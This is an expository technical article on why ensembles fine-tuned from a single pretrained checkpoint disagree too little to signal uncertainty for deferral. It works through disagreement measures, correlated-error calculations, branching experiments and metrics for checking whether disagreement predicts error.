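# Ensembles Fine-Tuned from One Pretrained Model: Why Their Members Agree Too Much to Signal Uncertainty

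## How disagreement between models is used to decide when to defer

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, that all receive the same task and the same input. Engineers have long built ensembles because the average of the members' predictions tends to be more accurate than a typical member alone. Disagreement between members is also useful because it is some evidence against trusting the answer. When members disagree about an input, the system can defer, which means handing the decision to a person or another system instead of acting. For example, an AI agent about to run a command on a company's server might pass the command to several safety classifiers and stop to ask the operator whenever their outputs differ widely.

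How well disagreement works as a signal to defer depends on how the members were trained. A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers of large language models usually train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as judging whether a command is safe. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training, and fine-tuning normally starts from a checkpoint from pretraining. A number called the seed determines the random choices in both stages, such as the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples.

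A developer can therefore get different members from one recipe by changing the seed for pretraining or fine-tuning. For a pretrain ensemble, the developer pretrains several times with different seeds and fine-tunes each result. For a fine-tune ensemble, the developer pretrains once and fine-tunes that checkpoint several times with different seeds. The branching point is when members with a shared history start to train separately. In a fine-tune ensemble, it comes after pretraining, which is nearly all of the training.

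### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself and remains however much is known. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a model trained to predict coin flips, which can't improve on a prediction of 50% heads however much it is trained.

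Deferral needs the first kind, because a person can only help by knowing something that the model does not. *Learning to defer*, a line of research that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes, makes this exact. The system pays for its own errors when it acts, and when it defers it pays for the person's errors plus a fixed cost of asking. Suppose that a wrong call costs 1 and a question costs 0.05. On a coin flip the system expects to lose 0.5 and so does the person, so asking only raises the bill to 0.55. Now take an input where the system is at 50% merely because its training never covered the case, while the person is right 95% of the time. Asking cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.10. The model's own prediction is the same in both cases, which is why a rule that defers wherever total uncertainty is highest can be a poor one. (If the chance of harm really is one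 half, the system can often just drop the action, without a question to anybody.)

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models and the inputs they receive. For example, what a user meant by an ambiguous instruction is irreducibly uncertain given only its text, but asking the user one question settles it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats asking as clarification rather than deferral, because the agent keeps control of the decision and has only gathered another input.

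### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement is how far the members' predictions differ on one input, and it can be measured in several ways. Suppose each of M members gives a probability that an action is safe. Their pooled prediction is the average of these probabilities. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance, which is the average squared difference between each member's probability and the pooled prediction.

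The other common measure is mutual information, which rests on entropy. For a yes-or-no question the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.693 nats when p is 0.5. The mutual information is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

I = H(pooled) − (1/M) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)].

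The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and the second is the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that exists only because the members differ, which is zero if they are all identical. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes this difference as the mutual information between the prediction and the index of the member that made it, or how much one would learn about the prediction from knowing which member made it.

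Three small ensembles show what these measures register and what they miss.

| Members' probabilities of "safe" | Pooled | Variance | Pooled entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same pooled prediction, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. In the first, two members are fairly confident in opposite directions. Their entropies are 0.325 each and the middle member's is 0.693, for a mean of 0.448, which is 0.245 nats below the pooled entropy of 0.693. In the second, every member has an entropy of 0.693, so the difference is zero. The usual interpretation is that the first ensemble shows epistemic uncertainty and the second shows aleatoric uncertainty.

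That interpretation is only partly reliable. Three members may all give 0.5 because the outcome is a coin flip or because none of them has learned anything about the case, and the calculation gives the same result either way. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes this criticism, arguing that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Mean member entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also includes any ignorance the members share.

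For the third ensemble, suppose that actions of this kind are never safe. All three members are then badly wrong, yet both measures are zero. Total entropy doesn't reveal the error either, since at 0.325 it is lower than in the other two rows. A system that required both low disagreement and a pooled probability of at least 0.8 would go ahead with the action.

The choice between variance and mutual information matters less than these limits. Smith and Gal show that variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two tend to rise and fall together. But mutual information stays small when the members are individually unsure, which matters when setting a threshold. If three members assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to one of two answers, they differ about which is more likely, yet their mutual information is only 0.013 nats. Gillis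 and Trappenberg give this as one reason researchers have proposed measures that compare members in pairs, though some of these become unstable when one member assigns almost no probability to an answer.

### Spread, and the error that produces no disagreement

A third quantity, the spread, relates disagreement to error. It is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction, which is how much pooling reduces the loss. Under the usual log loss, a prediction's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the action in the first row turns out to be safe, the members lose 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, an average of 1.034. The pooled prediction loses 0.693, so the spread is 0.341. If the action in the third row turns out to be unsafe, every member loses 2.303, and so does the pool. The members' predictions are identical, so the spread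 is zero however large the loss is.

Under squared error the relation is especially clean, and old. In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that

error of the pool = average error of the members − variance of the members.

The identity follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the pool plus the pool's difference from the truth, then squaring and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their mean sum to zero. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to yes-or-no forecasts like the ones above. For questions with more than two possible answers, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) adds up the variances of the answers' probabilities, and the same equality holds.

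The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so by the identity, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their variance. When members disagree strongly, at least some of them must be far from the correct answer, even if we don't know what it is. But Krogh and Vedelsby noted that low disagreement does not imply low error, and that a strongly biased ensemble will agree even on inputs outside its training set.

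Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, apply the split to the log loss of language models. They first subtract the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the text. The rest of the average member's loss is epistemic if the model is calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They call one part of this remainder, the spread, visible, and the other part, the remaining loss of the pooled prediction, invisible. The invisible part includes the error shared by all members, which produces no disagreement.

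Variance and mutual information depend only on the predictions, so a system can compute them before it acts. When a pool averages probabilities, its spread generally depends on the outcome, so it is mainly useful for evaluating an ensemble afterwards. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly average log probabilities instead, partly because the spread on a given input then depends only on the predictions.

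### The deferral rule and its assumption

The system computes how much the models disagree on the current input. If the disagreement is below a threshold, the system acts; otherwise, it asks for help. Lowering the threshold makes it ask more often and, if disagreement predicts mistakes, make fewer of them.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) applies such a rule in robotics, where a novice controller, made up of an ensemble of models, learns by imitating an expert. At each time step during training, the novice acts only if the variance of its members' proposed actions is below one threshold and its mean action is within another threshold of the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts. A deployed system doesn't have the expert's action for comparison, so it has to rely on the variance test. *ReDAct* (2026) uses the same form of rule for a language-model agent. A small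 model proposes the next action, and a larger model takes over if an uncertainty score is too high, but that score comes from one model's token probabilities rather than from an ensemble.

Menda and colleagues assume that experts rarely go near failure, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous, and that variance across the ensemble indicates unfamiliarity. They tested an ensemble of ten small networks on an inverted pendulum and report that the variance rule let the novice act near states that the training data covered. A rule based only on distance from the expert's action also let the novice act in other states where its action happened to match the expert's.

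Every version assumes that members disagree on inputs where the training data did not settle the answer. There is a reasonable argument for this. A finite training set rarely determines a network's weights, and many settings fit the data about equally well but give different answers on new inputs. If the members are a fair sample of those settings, they will agree where the data settled the answer and disagree where it did not. But the argument depends on the sample being fair. Members that are similar for some other reason will also agree where the data did not settle the answer, which is the third row of the table. No threshold on disagreement catches that case, because one strict enough to defer when disagreement is zero would send every input to the person.

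### From deep ensembles to fine-tune ensembles

The modern form of the method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks from scratch, five by default, each on the full training set but with different random initial weights and a different shuffling of the data. They found that this randomness was enough, and that giving each network its own resample of the data, a standard way to make ensembles diverse, made the results worse.

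To test the uncertainty estimates, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, which are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its pooled prediction on letters rose, as it should. They also proposed trusting the model only above a chosen confidence and otherwise deferring to something else, such as a human. They applied this threshold to the confidence of the pooled prediction, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They also examined disagreement between the networks, which was higher for letters that looked unlike any digit and lowest for the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

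Training five networks from scratch is practical when the networks are small. With large language models, it means pretraining five models, and training on the task alone is unrealistic because labeled examples are scarce. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes this problem for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's outputs. Earlier researchers had needed just under 100,000 human comparisons to train a good summarizer, even starting from a pretrained model. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take more than four years of full-time work, and a model without pretraining would need far more. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank additions to them, has since further reduced the resources needed for each extra fine-tuning run.

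It became natural to build an ensemble by pretraining once and fine-tuning several times. Gleave and Irving gave each member a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized last layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons. Each member trained on its own random half of the comparisons, at double weight. They interpreted the variance of the members' probabilities as epistemic uncertainty, as in a deep ensemble trained from scratch. But every layer except the last had started from identical weights, and they came to suspect that this left the members too alike for the variance to predict error well.

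## Why models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay alike

The members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. Only fine-tuning can make them differ, and it is usually too short, and its updates too small, for them to become very different. Gleave and Irving came to suspect this similarity in their reward models.

### What differs between members

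Fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early pretrained language model, differ in three ways when only the random seed changes (Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues, 2022, *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*). The new output layer starts from different random values, the training examples arrive in a different order, and dropout switches off a different random selection of the network's units at each training step. A developer can add a fourth difference by giving each member its own sample of the data, as Gleave and Irving did.

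All the pretrained weights start out identical. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, count 109 million weights in the base version of BERT and 1,536 in the new output layer for a task with two possible answers, so only about one weight in 70,000 starts from a different value. The members also start with the same features, which are patterns in the input that the network has learned to detect. Suppose pretraining left no feature that separates deleting a temporary folder from deleting a backup. Every member then starts out unable to tell the two apart and can learn the difference only from the fine-tuning examples. If those examples never include such a pair, no member will learn the difference, whatever its seed.

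Kobayashi and colleagues found that resampling the training data helped only a little. They compared ordinary five-member ensembles with ensembles whose members each trained on a random 90% of the examples. On paraphrase recognition, pooling raised the score by 1.32 points with resampling and 0.86 without it. But the members that saw less data were individually worse, so the resampled ensemble still scored slightly lower, at 84.19 against 84.34. On rating how similar two sentences are, resampling did not increase the gain from pooling.

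### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured how far BERT's attention weights moved during fine-tuning on eight language tasks. The fine-tuned weights were at an angular distance of 0.001 to 0.027 from the pretrained ones, on a scale where unrelated weights are 0.5 apart. The distance grew with the number of training updates, which ranged from 234 to 36,816. Two members that stay this close to the checkpoint must also be close to each other. *SPDF* (2023) reports that larger language models move even less.

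It is harder to say what share of the weights changes, because studies differ in their models, training and counting rules. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on math word problems moved 15% to 31% of the weights by more than one millionth in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. The average change relative to a weight's original size was 13% to 26%, but a weight that starts near zero can change by a large percentage while hardly moving. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% to 99% of the weights changed in other models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

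A pretrained model may need very little change to perform a new task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set fewer than 0.05% of a language model's weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. This matched full fine-tuning in three kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. If deleting so few weights is enough, most of what the model needed for the task was already in the checkpoint, which all members of a fine-tuned ensemble share.

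Fine-tuning can also change many of the same weights in each member. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, trained one model twice with different seeds on the same preference dataset, which pairs better answers with worse ones. Each run changed about 37% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected if the positions had been random.

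Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five reinforcement learning runs from one checkpoint, even though the runs used different data and algorithms. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the pretrained weights without changing the network's outputs. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights influences the later changes. They also showed that 16-bit storage hides many small changes, so raw counts of changed weights understate how much of the network reinforcement learning affects.

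None of this proves that members make the same mistakes. Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions, and a small change in weights can have a large effect on the output. Conversely, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks from different points in a single training run can have very different weights and still make very similar predictions.

### Ending in the same basin

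Researchers often picture training as movement over a landscape, where the position is the full set of weights and the height is the loss. A basin is a region of low loss. The word is often used loosely, but in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) define it precisely. The region must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly constant inside it and rise just outside.

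There is a simple test of whether two networks A and B with the same architecture share a basin. Mix their weights as

(1 − λ) · A + λ · B,

and measure the loss as λ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises sharply along the way, there is a barrier between them and they are in different basins.

Neyshabur and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, clip art, quick drawings or photographs. Some had first been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, while others started from random weights. They generally found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, but a clear barrier between two trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to keep two networks together. Pretraining had also brought the checkpoint into a basin that later runs did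 not leave. Even networks fine-tuned on different kinds of images, such as clip art and photographs, ended up in the same basin.

The fine-tuned networks also had more similar weights and internal features than networks trained from scratch. Two fine-tuned clip-art classifiers were 178 units apart in their weights, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. For X-ray classifiers the distances were 200 and 255, a much smaller difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the internal features of fine-tuned X-ray classifiers was 0.67 at the first layer, 0.82 at the next stage and 0.16 at the last stage. For those trained from scratch, it never exceeded 0.05. So the fine-tuned networks differed mostly in their later layers.

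Their evidence on mistakes is more mixed than their summary suggests. On clip art, the fine-tuned pair had fewer mistakes that only one network made (1,203, against 1,631 for the pair trained from scratch), but it also made far fewer mistakes overall. Of the images that at least one network got wrong, the fine-tuned networks differed on 28% and the networks trained from scratch on 23%, so by this measure the fine-tuned pair was slightly more varied. The X-ray comparison is fairer because the two kinds of network were about equally accurate. The fine-tuned pair shared a larger fraction of its mistakes on all five X-ray conditions. For the first condition, the fine-tuned networks differed on 24% of the cases that either got wrong, against 30% for the pair trained from scratch.

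Fort and colleagues trained small image classifiers from different random weights and found that the networks reached similar accuracy but made different predictions. They also made new networks by altering a trained one in four ways, such as adding random noise to its weights, and the predictions of these networks stayed close to the original's. At a given accuracy, the separately trained networks varied more in their predictions than the altered ones, and the difference was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

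This likeness makes fine-tuned ensembles less accurate. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of five image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles fine-tuned from five separately pretrained checkpoints. On a task with 100 kinds of object, the single-checkpoint ensembles were 85.5% accurate and the others 87.2%. On a task with 397 kinds of scene, the single-checkpoint ensembles were 62.2% accurate and the others 64.7%. The gap remained when the researchers corrupted the object images with noise and other distortions. They confirmed that members from one checkpoint shared a basin, and their attempts to push members out of it made the ensemble worse.

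Models in one basin need not be alike. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, using small image classifiers trained without a pretrained checkpoint. They trained one network part of the way, then continued it five times with different data orders. The five resulting networks shared a basin, and their ensemble reached 75.9% on a 100-class task, against 78.2% for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. But when they trained networks within a single basin to imitate the separately trained ones, they recovered much of the lost performance. A basin therefore has room for varied models, though ordinary training does not produce them. The imitation required the separately trained networks, so it did not avoid the work of training them. A shared basin is perhaps best read as a sign of shared training rather than as a sufficient cause of agreement.

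### Why shared error produces no disagreement

A short calculation shows what likeness does to the deferral signal. Let a member's error be its prediction minus the truth. Suppose that each member's error averages zero and has variance v, and that the errors of any two members have correlation r, between 0 and 1. The error of member i can then be written as

eᵢ = c + uᵢ,

where c is the shared error, with variance rv, and uᵢ is the member's own error, with variance (1 − r)v. The members' own errors are uncorrelated with each other and with c.

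The difference between two members' predictions is

eᵢ − eⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ.

The shared error cancels, however large it is. The average squared difference is 2v(1 − r). The sample variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between pairs, so

expected sample variance between members = v(1 − r).

(This version of the variance divides by M − 1. Dividing by M instead, as in the earlier examples, multiplies the result by (M − 1)/M.)

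Averaging the predictions reduces the members' own errors but leaves the shared error untouched:

variance of the pooled error = v(r + (1 − r)/M).

The next table sets v to 1.

| Correlation r | Expected sample variance | Pooled error variance, 5 members | Pooled error variance, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.99 |

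As the correlation rises, the pool's error grows while its members agree more. With r = 0.9, the variance among members is only a tenth of the true variance of a member's error. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide 0.1 by the five members and expect the pool to have an error variance of 0.02. The actual variance is 0.92, 46 times as large.

Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement less noisy, but the value being estimated is still 0.1. If the members' own errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the sample variance with M members is √(2/(M − 1)) times its expected value, or 71% of it with five members and 14% with a hundred.

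If r were 0.9 on every input, the damage to deferral would be small. Disagreement would be a tenth of the true variance everywhere, so the inputs would keep the same order and a lower threshold would compensate. But r can vary between inputs, which is a more serious problem. If one input has v = 1 and r = 0.99, and another has v = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.01 on the first and 0.05 on the second. A system with a threshold between the two would defer on the second input and act on the first, where the typical squared error is ten times as large.

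The members' predictions alone are not enough to determine which situation applies. Adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a given pattern of disagreement is compatible with any amount of shared error. Estimating r requires inputs with known answers, and the estimate may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

### The visible and invisible parts of the loss

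For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same division in terms of loss:

average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (pooled loss − irreducible loss).

The left side is the average member's reducible loss, of which the spread is the visible part and the bracket the invisible part.

Two pairs of small language models from the experiments show how shared training moves loss from the visible part to the invisible part. Each model has about 2.8 million parameters (weights) and predicts text one byte, or roughly one character, at a time. The models in the first pair trained independently, while those in the second shared the first 62.5% of their training. Losses are in bits per byte.

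| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |
| First 62.5% of training shared | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |

The average member is equally good in both pairs, so testing each member separately would not reveal the problem. But sharing most of the training removed three quarters of the spread, and the pooled loss rose by as much as the spread fell.

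Even in the independent pair, the spread between members captures little of their loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the irreducible loss for this kind of model at roughly 0.59 to 0.64 bits per byte, which leaves the average member with 0.90 to 0.95 bits of reducible loss. The spread is only about 3% of that in the independent pair, and branching late cuts it to 0.8%. Part of the reason is that each ensemble has only two members. By the (M − 1)/M factor above, a very large ensemble would show about twice the spread of a pair. The spread also tends to be a larger share of reducible loss in larger models. These models are small, and much of their error comes from limits they all share, which the spread does not capture.

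### How much spread survives a late branching point

Those two pairs come from a larger experiment that varied the branching point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, on educational web pages, using 200 bytes of text per parameter. They saved checkpoints after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter and started a second run from each. This branch kept the saved weights and the state of the training algorithm but saw the remaining text in a different order. They compared the spread between the original run and the branch with the spread between two runs that differed in initial weights and in data order from the start.

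| Branching point (bytes per parameter) | Share of training in common | Spread kept, range over six sizes | Spread kept, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 90–104% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 83–97% | 83% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 66–72% | 66% |
| 125 | 62.5% | 25–38% | 30% |

The first row shows that data order alone can produce substantial variety. Two runs with the same initial weights, differing only in the order of the later data, had almost as much spread as independent runs. When the initial weights differed, also changing the data order added only about 4% to the spread. Either difference seems to be enough to produce most of the spread if it is introduced early. In a fine-tuned ensemble, the data order differs only after pretraining has settled most of the weights.

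The weights show the same pattern. When the branch was made at 1 byte per parameter, its final weights had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.58 with the original's, depending on the model's size. When it was made at 125 bytes per parameter, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97.

With b as the branching point and T as the full length of training, the researchers fitted this formula:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

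The exponent is close to one half, so the loss of spread grows roughly with the square root of the shared part of training. Even a little sharing therefore reduces the spread noticeably. Branching halfway through the run loses about 63% of the spread, and by extrapolation, branching with a tenth of the run left would lose about 82%.

The formula can't hold all the way to the end of training. At b = T there is no separate training, so the two models are identical and the spread must be zero, but the formula still leaves 14% of it. The measurements also stop at a branching point of 62.5%, while fine-tuning often starts after more than 99% of all training, where the formula is least reliable.

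The experiment also had only one original run and one independent run at each size, so it can't show how much the results would vary if repeated. The formula leaves out the smallest model, whose earliest branch had slightly more spread than its independent pair. A second fit, on held-out text from the training source, gave similar numbers, 0.846 and 0.467. But at the latest branching point, the largest model kept 38% of the spread and the second smallest only 25%. If that trend continues, models with billions of parameters might lose less spread than the formula predicts.

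Applying the result to a fine-tune ensemble is also an inference, because the branches continued pretraining on the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the task. Members may diverge more on questions that pretraining did not settle, and a new random output layer adds some variety. But fine-tuning is often much shorter than the last 37.5% of pretraining, and training only LoRA additions from the latest checkpoint cut the spread by a further factor of two to four. The accuracy gap that Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured after actual fine-tuning is consistent with the branching experiment, though it comes from image classifiers and does not measure the lost spread. We can reasonably expect a fine-tune ensemble to lose much of the disagreement that separate pretraining would give, but we should not use the formula to calculate how much.

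## Testing whether disagreement predicts error

A fine-tuned ensemble can lose much of its disagreement and still be useful for deferral, as long as the remaining disagreement is highest where the answers are wrong. Checking this requires a test on inputs with known answers.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to decide which errors count. A safety classifier that lets a harmful command through has usually made a worse mistake than one that blocks a harmless command, but a count of all errors treats the two the same. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), pooling two image classifiers reduced the total number of mistakes in sorting cervical cells, but the pool missed more of the abnormal cells, which is the more serious mistake in screening.

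Deferral also helps only with errors that a person would correct, so it doesn't help with random outcomes such as coin flips. Ambiguous questions cause a related problem, because several different answers may be acceptable. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an error predictor based on how much a model's answers varied in meaning put the chance of a mistake on an ambiguous question at 73.8%. Ambiguous test inputs need their own label so that ambiguity isn't counted as ignorance.

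The test needs two sets of inputs not used in training. One should resemble the training data, and the other should differ from it as real inputs might, such as images from a new hospital or commands for an unfamiliar system. Good results on the first set may not carry over to the second. In a robot study described later, disagreement even fell as error rose. It also helps to choose the deferral threshold on one part of each set and count errors on the rest, because a threshold will look better than it is on the inputs used to choose it.

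The next step is to run every member on every input and sort the inputs by disagreement. If the members are reward models, it is better to measure disagreement on the predicted probability that one output beats the other than on raw scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one output is than another, so adding 5 points to all its scores for a prompt changes none of its preferences. Two members can therefore give very different scores and still agree on every comparison, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

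The ranking by disagreement should then at least beat random choice, because sending any requests to a reliable person removes some errors. Xu and colleagues compared uncertainty with random choice for a single reward model that passed some cases to a slower, stronger model. Choosing cases by uncertainty gave more accurate results than choosing the same number at random. An ensemble's disagreement should also beat the entropy of one member, which needs only a single run, and the confidence of the ensemble's pooled prediction, which needs no further model runs.

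Suppose an ensemble of safety classifiers judges 1,000 requests and its pooled answer is wrong on 100 of them. An operator has time to review 100 requests and always decides correctly. Reviewing 100 requests at random would catch 10 errors on average. Suppose the 100 requests on which the members disagree most contain 30 errors, so reviewing those leaves 70. Suppose also that one member used alone makes 110 errors, and the 100 requests where its predictions have the highest entropy contain 35 of them.

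| Rule for choosing 100 requests | Errors before deferral | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate on the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Most disagreement | 100 | 30 | 70 | 7.8% |
| Highest entropy of one member | 110 | 35 | 75 | 8.3% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The single member's entropy catches more errors than disagreement does, but the single member also makes more errors than the ensemble, so more go uncaught. In this example, running the whole ensemble leaves five fewer errors per thousand requests, and a developer would have to decide whether that is worth running the extra members. Small differences can also be due to chance. A random rule would usually catch between 4 and 16 errors here, so catching 30 is clearly better than chance, but catching 14 would not be.

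### Scoring a ranking

When errors come in degrees, such as the gap between a predicted probability and the true one, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value by its rank and asks how closely the two sets of ranks match. With n inputs and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five inputs have disagreement ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and error ranks of 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means error rank tends neither to rise nor to fall as disagreement rank rises.

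When answers are either right or wrong, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen error has more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the invented example, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.61 if answers are ordered randomly within the top 100 and within the other 900.

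The AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, but an operator reviews only the top of it. Another rule could place 10 errors in the top 100, 72 in the next 500 and 18 in the last 400. Its AUROC would also be 0.61, but an operator who can review 100 requests would do no better with it than by choosing at random.

A curve shows what happens at every budget. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers. As the system defers more, coverage falls, and if the ranking is any good, risk falls too. Many papers report the area under this risk-coverage curve, or AURC, for which lower is better. If e is the error rate with no deferral, then on a large test set

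AURC of a random ranking = e

AURC of a perfect ranking = e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e).

With an error rate of 10%, a random ranking has an expected AURC of 0.10 and an ideal ranking has one of 0.005. Both values depend on accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if it is worse at ranking its own mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) therefore measures how far a ranking falls short of the ideal one. It trains an extra network to predict the classifier's loss, and if the network's ranking is better than the original, the original had room to improve. Among four methods for image classifiers, an ensemble of five models had the least room to improve, though it ranked images by pooled confidence rather than by disagreement.

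Disagreement can be useful even if it ranks inputs less well overall than one model's entropy, because it may detect different errors. One way to test this is to take the inputs on which one member is most confident and check whether disagreement is higher on those that member gets wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) did this for the 5% of answers with the lowest single-model uncertainty and found more disagreement on the wrong ones. That disagreement was between different language models, so the result might not hold for an ensemble fine-tuned from one model.

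### The reward-model study that raised the problem

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned reward models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The training data had 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member of an ensemble started from the same language model, with a new final layer, and trained on its own random half of these comparisons. To test the models on shifted data, Gleave and Irving used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles.

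They first tested disagreement indirectly, through active learning, in which the model helps to choose its own training data. If members disagree most on what the ensemble hasn't yet learned, labeling the comparisons they disagree on should improve it most. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one and received the human label, until it had 4,096 labels. One version picked the comparison with the highest variance between members, another picked the one on which the model was least confident, and a third followed the predictions of a randomly chosen member. Over five training runs of the 417-million-parameter model, none of these versions produced significantly more accurate models than random choice did, on either Reddit posts or news.

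This result has several possible explanations. The variance might be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, or it might measure that uncertainty well but be a poor guide to which labels are useful. The comparisons might also have all been about equally informative, in which case no method could do much better than chance.

To test the variance directly, Gleave and Irving needed to know how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison. A single human label isn't enough to measure this. If 70% of people would prefer the first summary, a model that predicts 70% is exactly right, but the label will often favor the second. So they trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, drawing each label at random according to the oracle's probabilities.

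The aleatoric uncertainty was then known exactly, so any gap between the model's probability and the oracle's was error. They measured this error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they differ more. They computed the rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities.

The correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variance in the ranks of the errors. Larger models did modestly better. Resampling the data raised the average correlation slightly, but the difference was within the noise.

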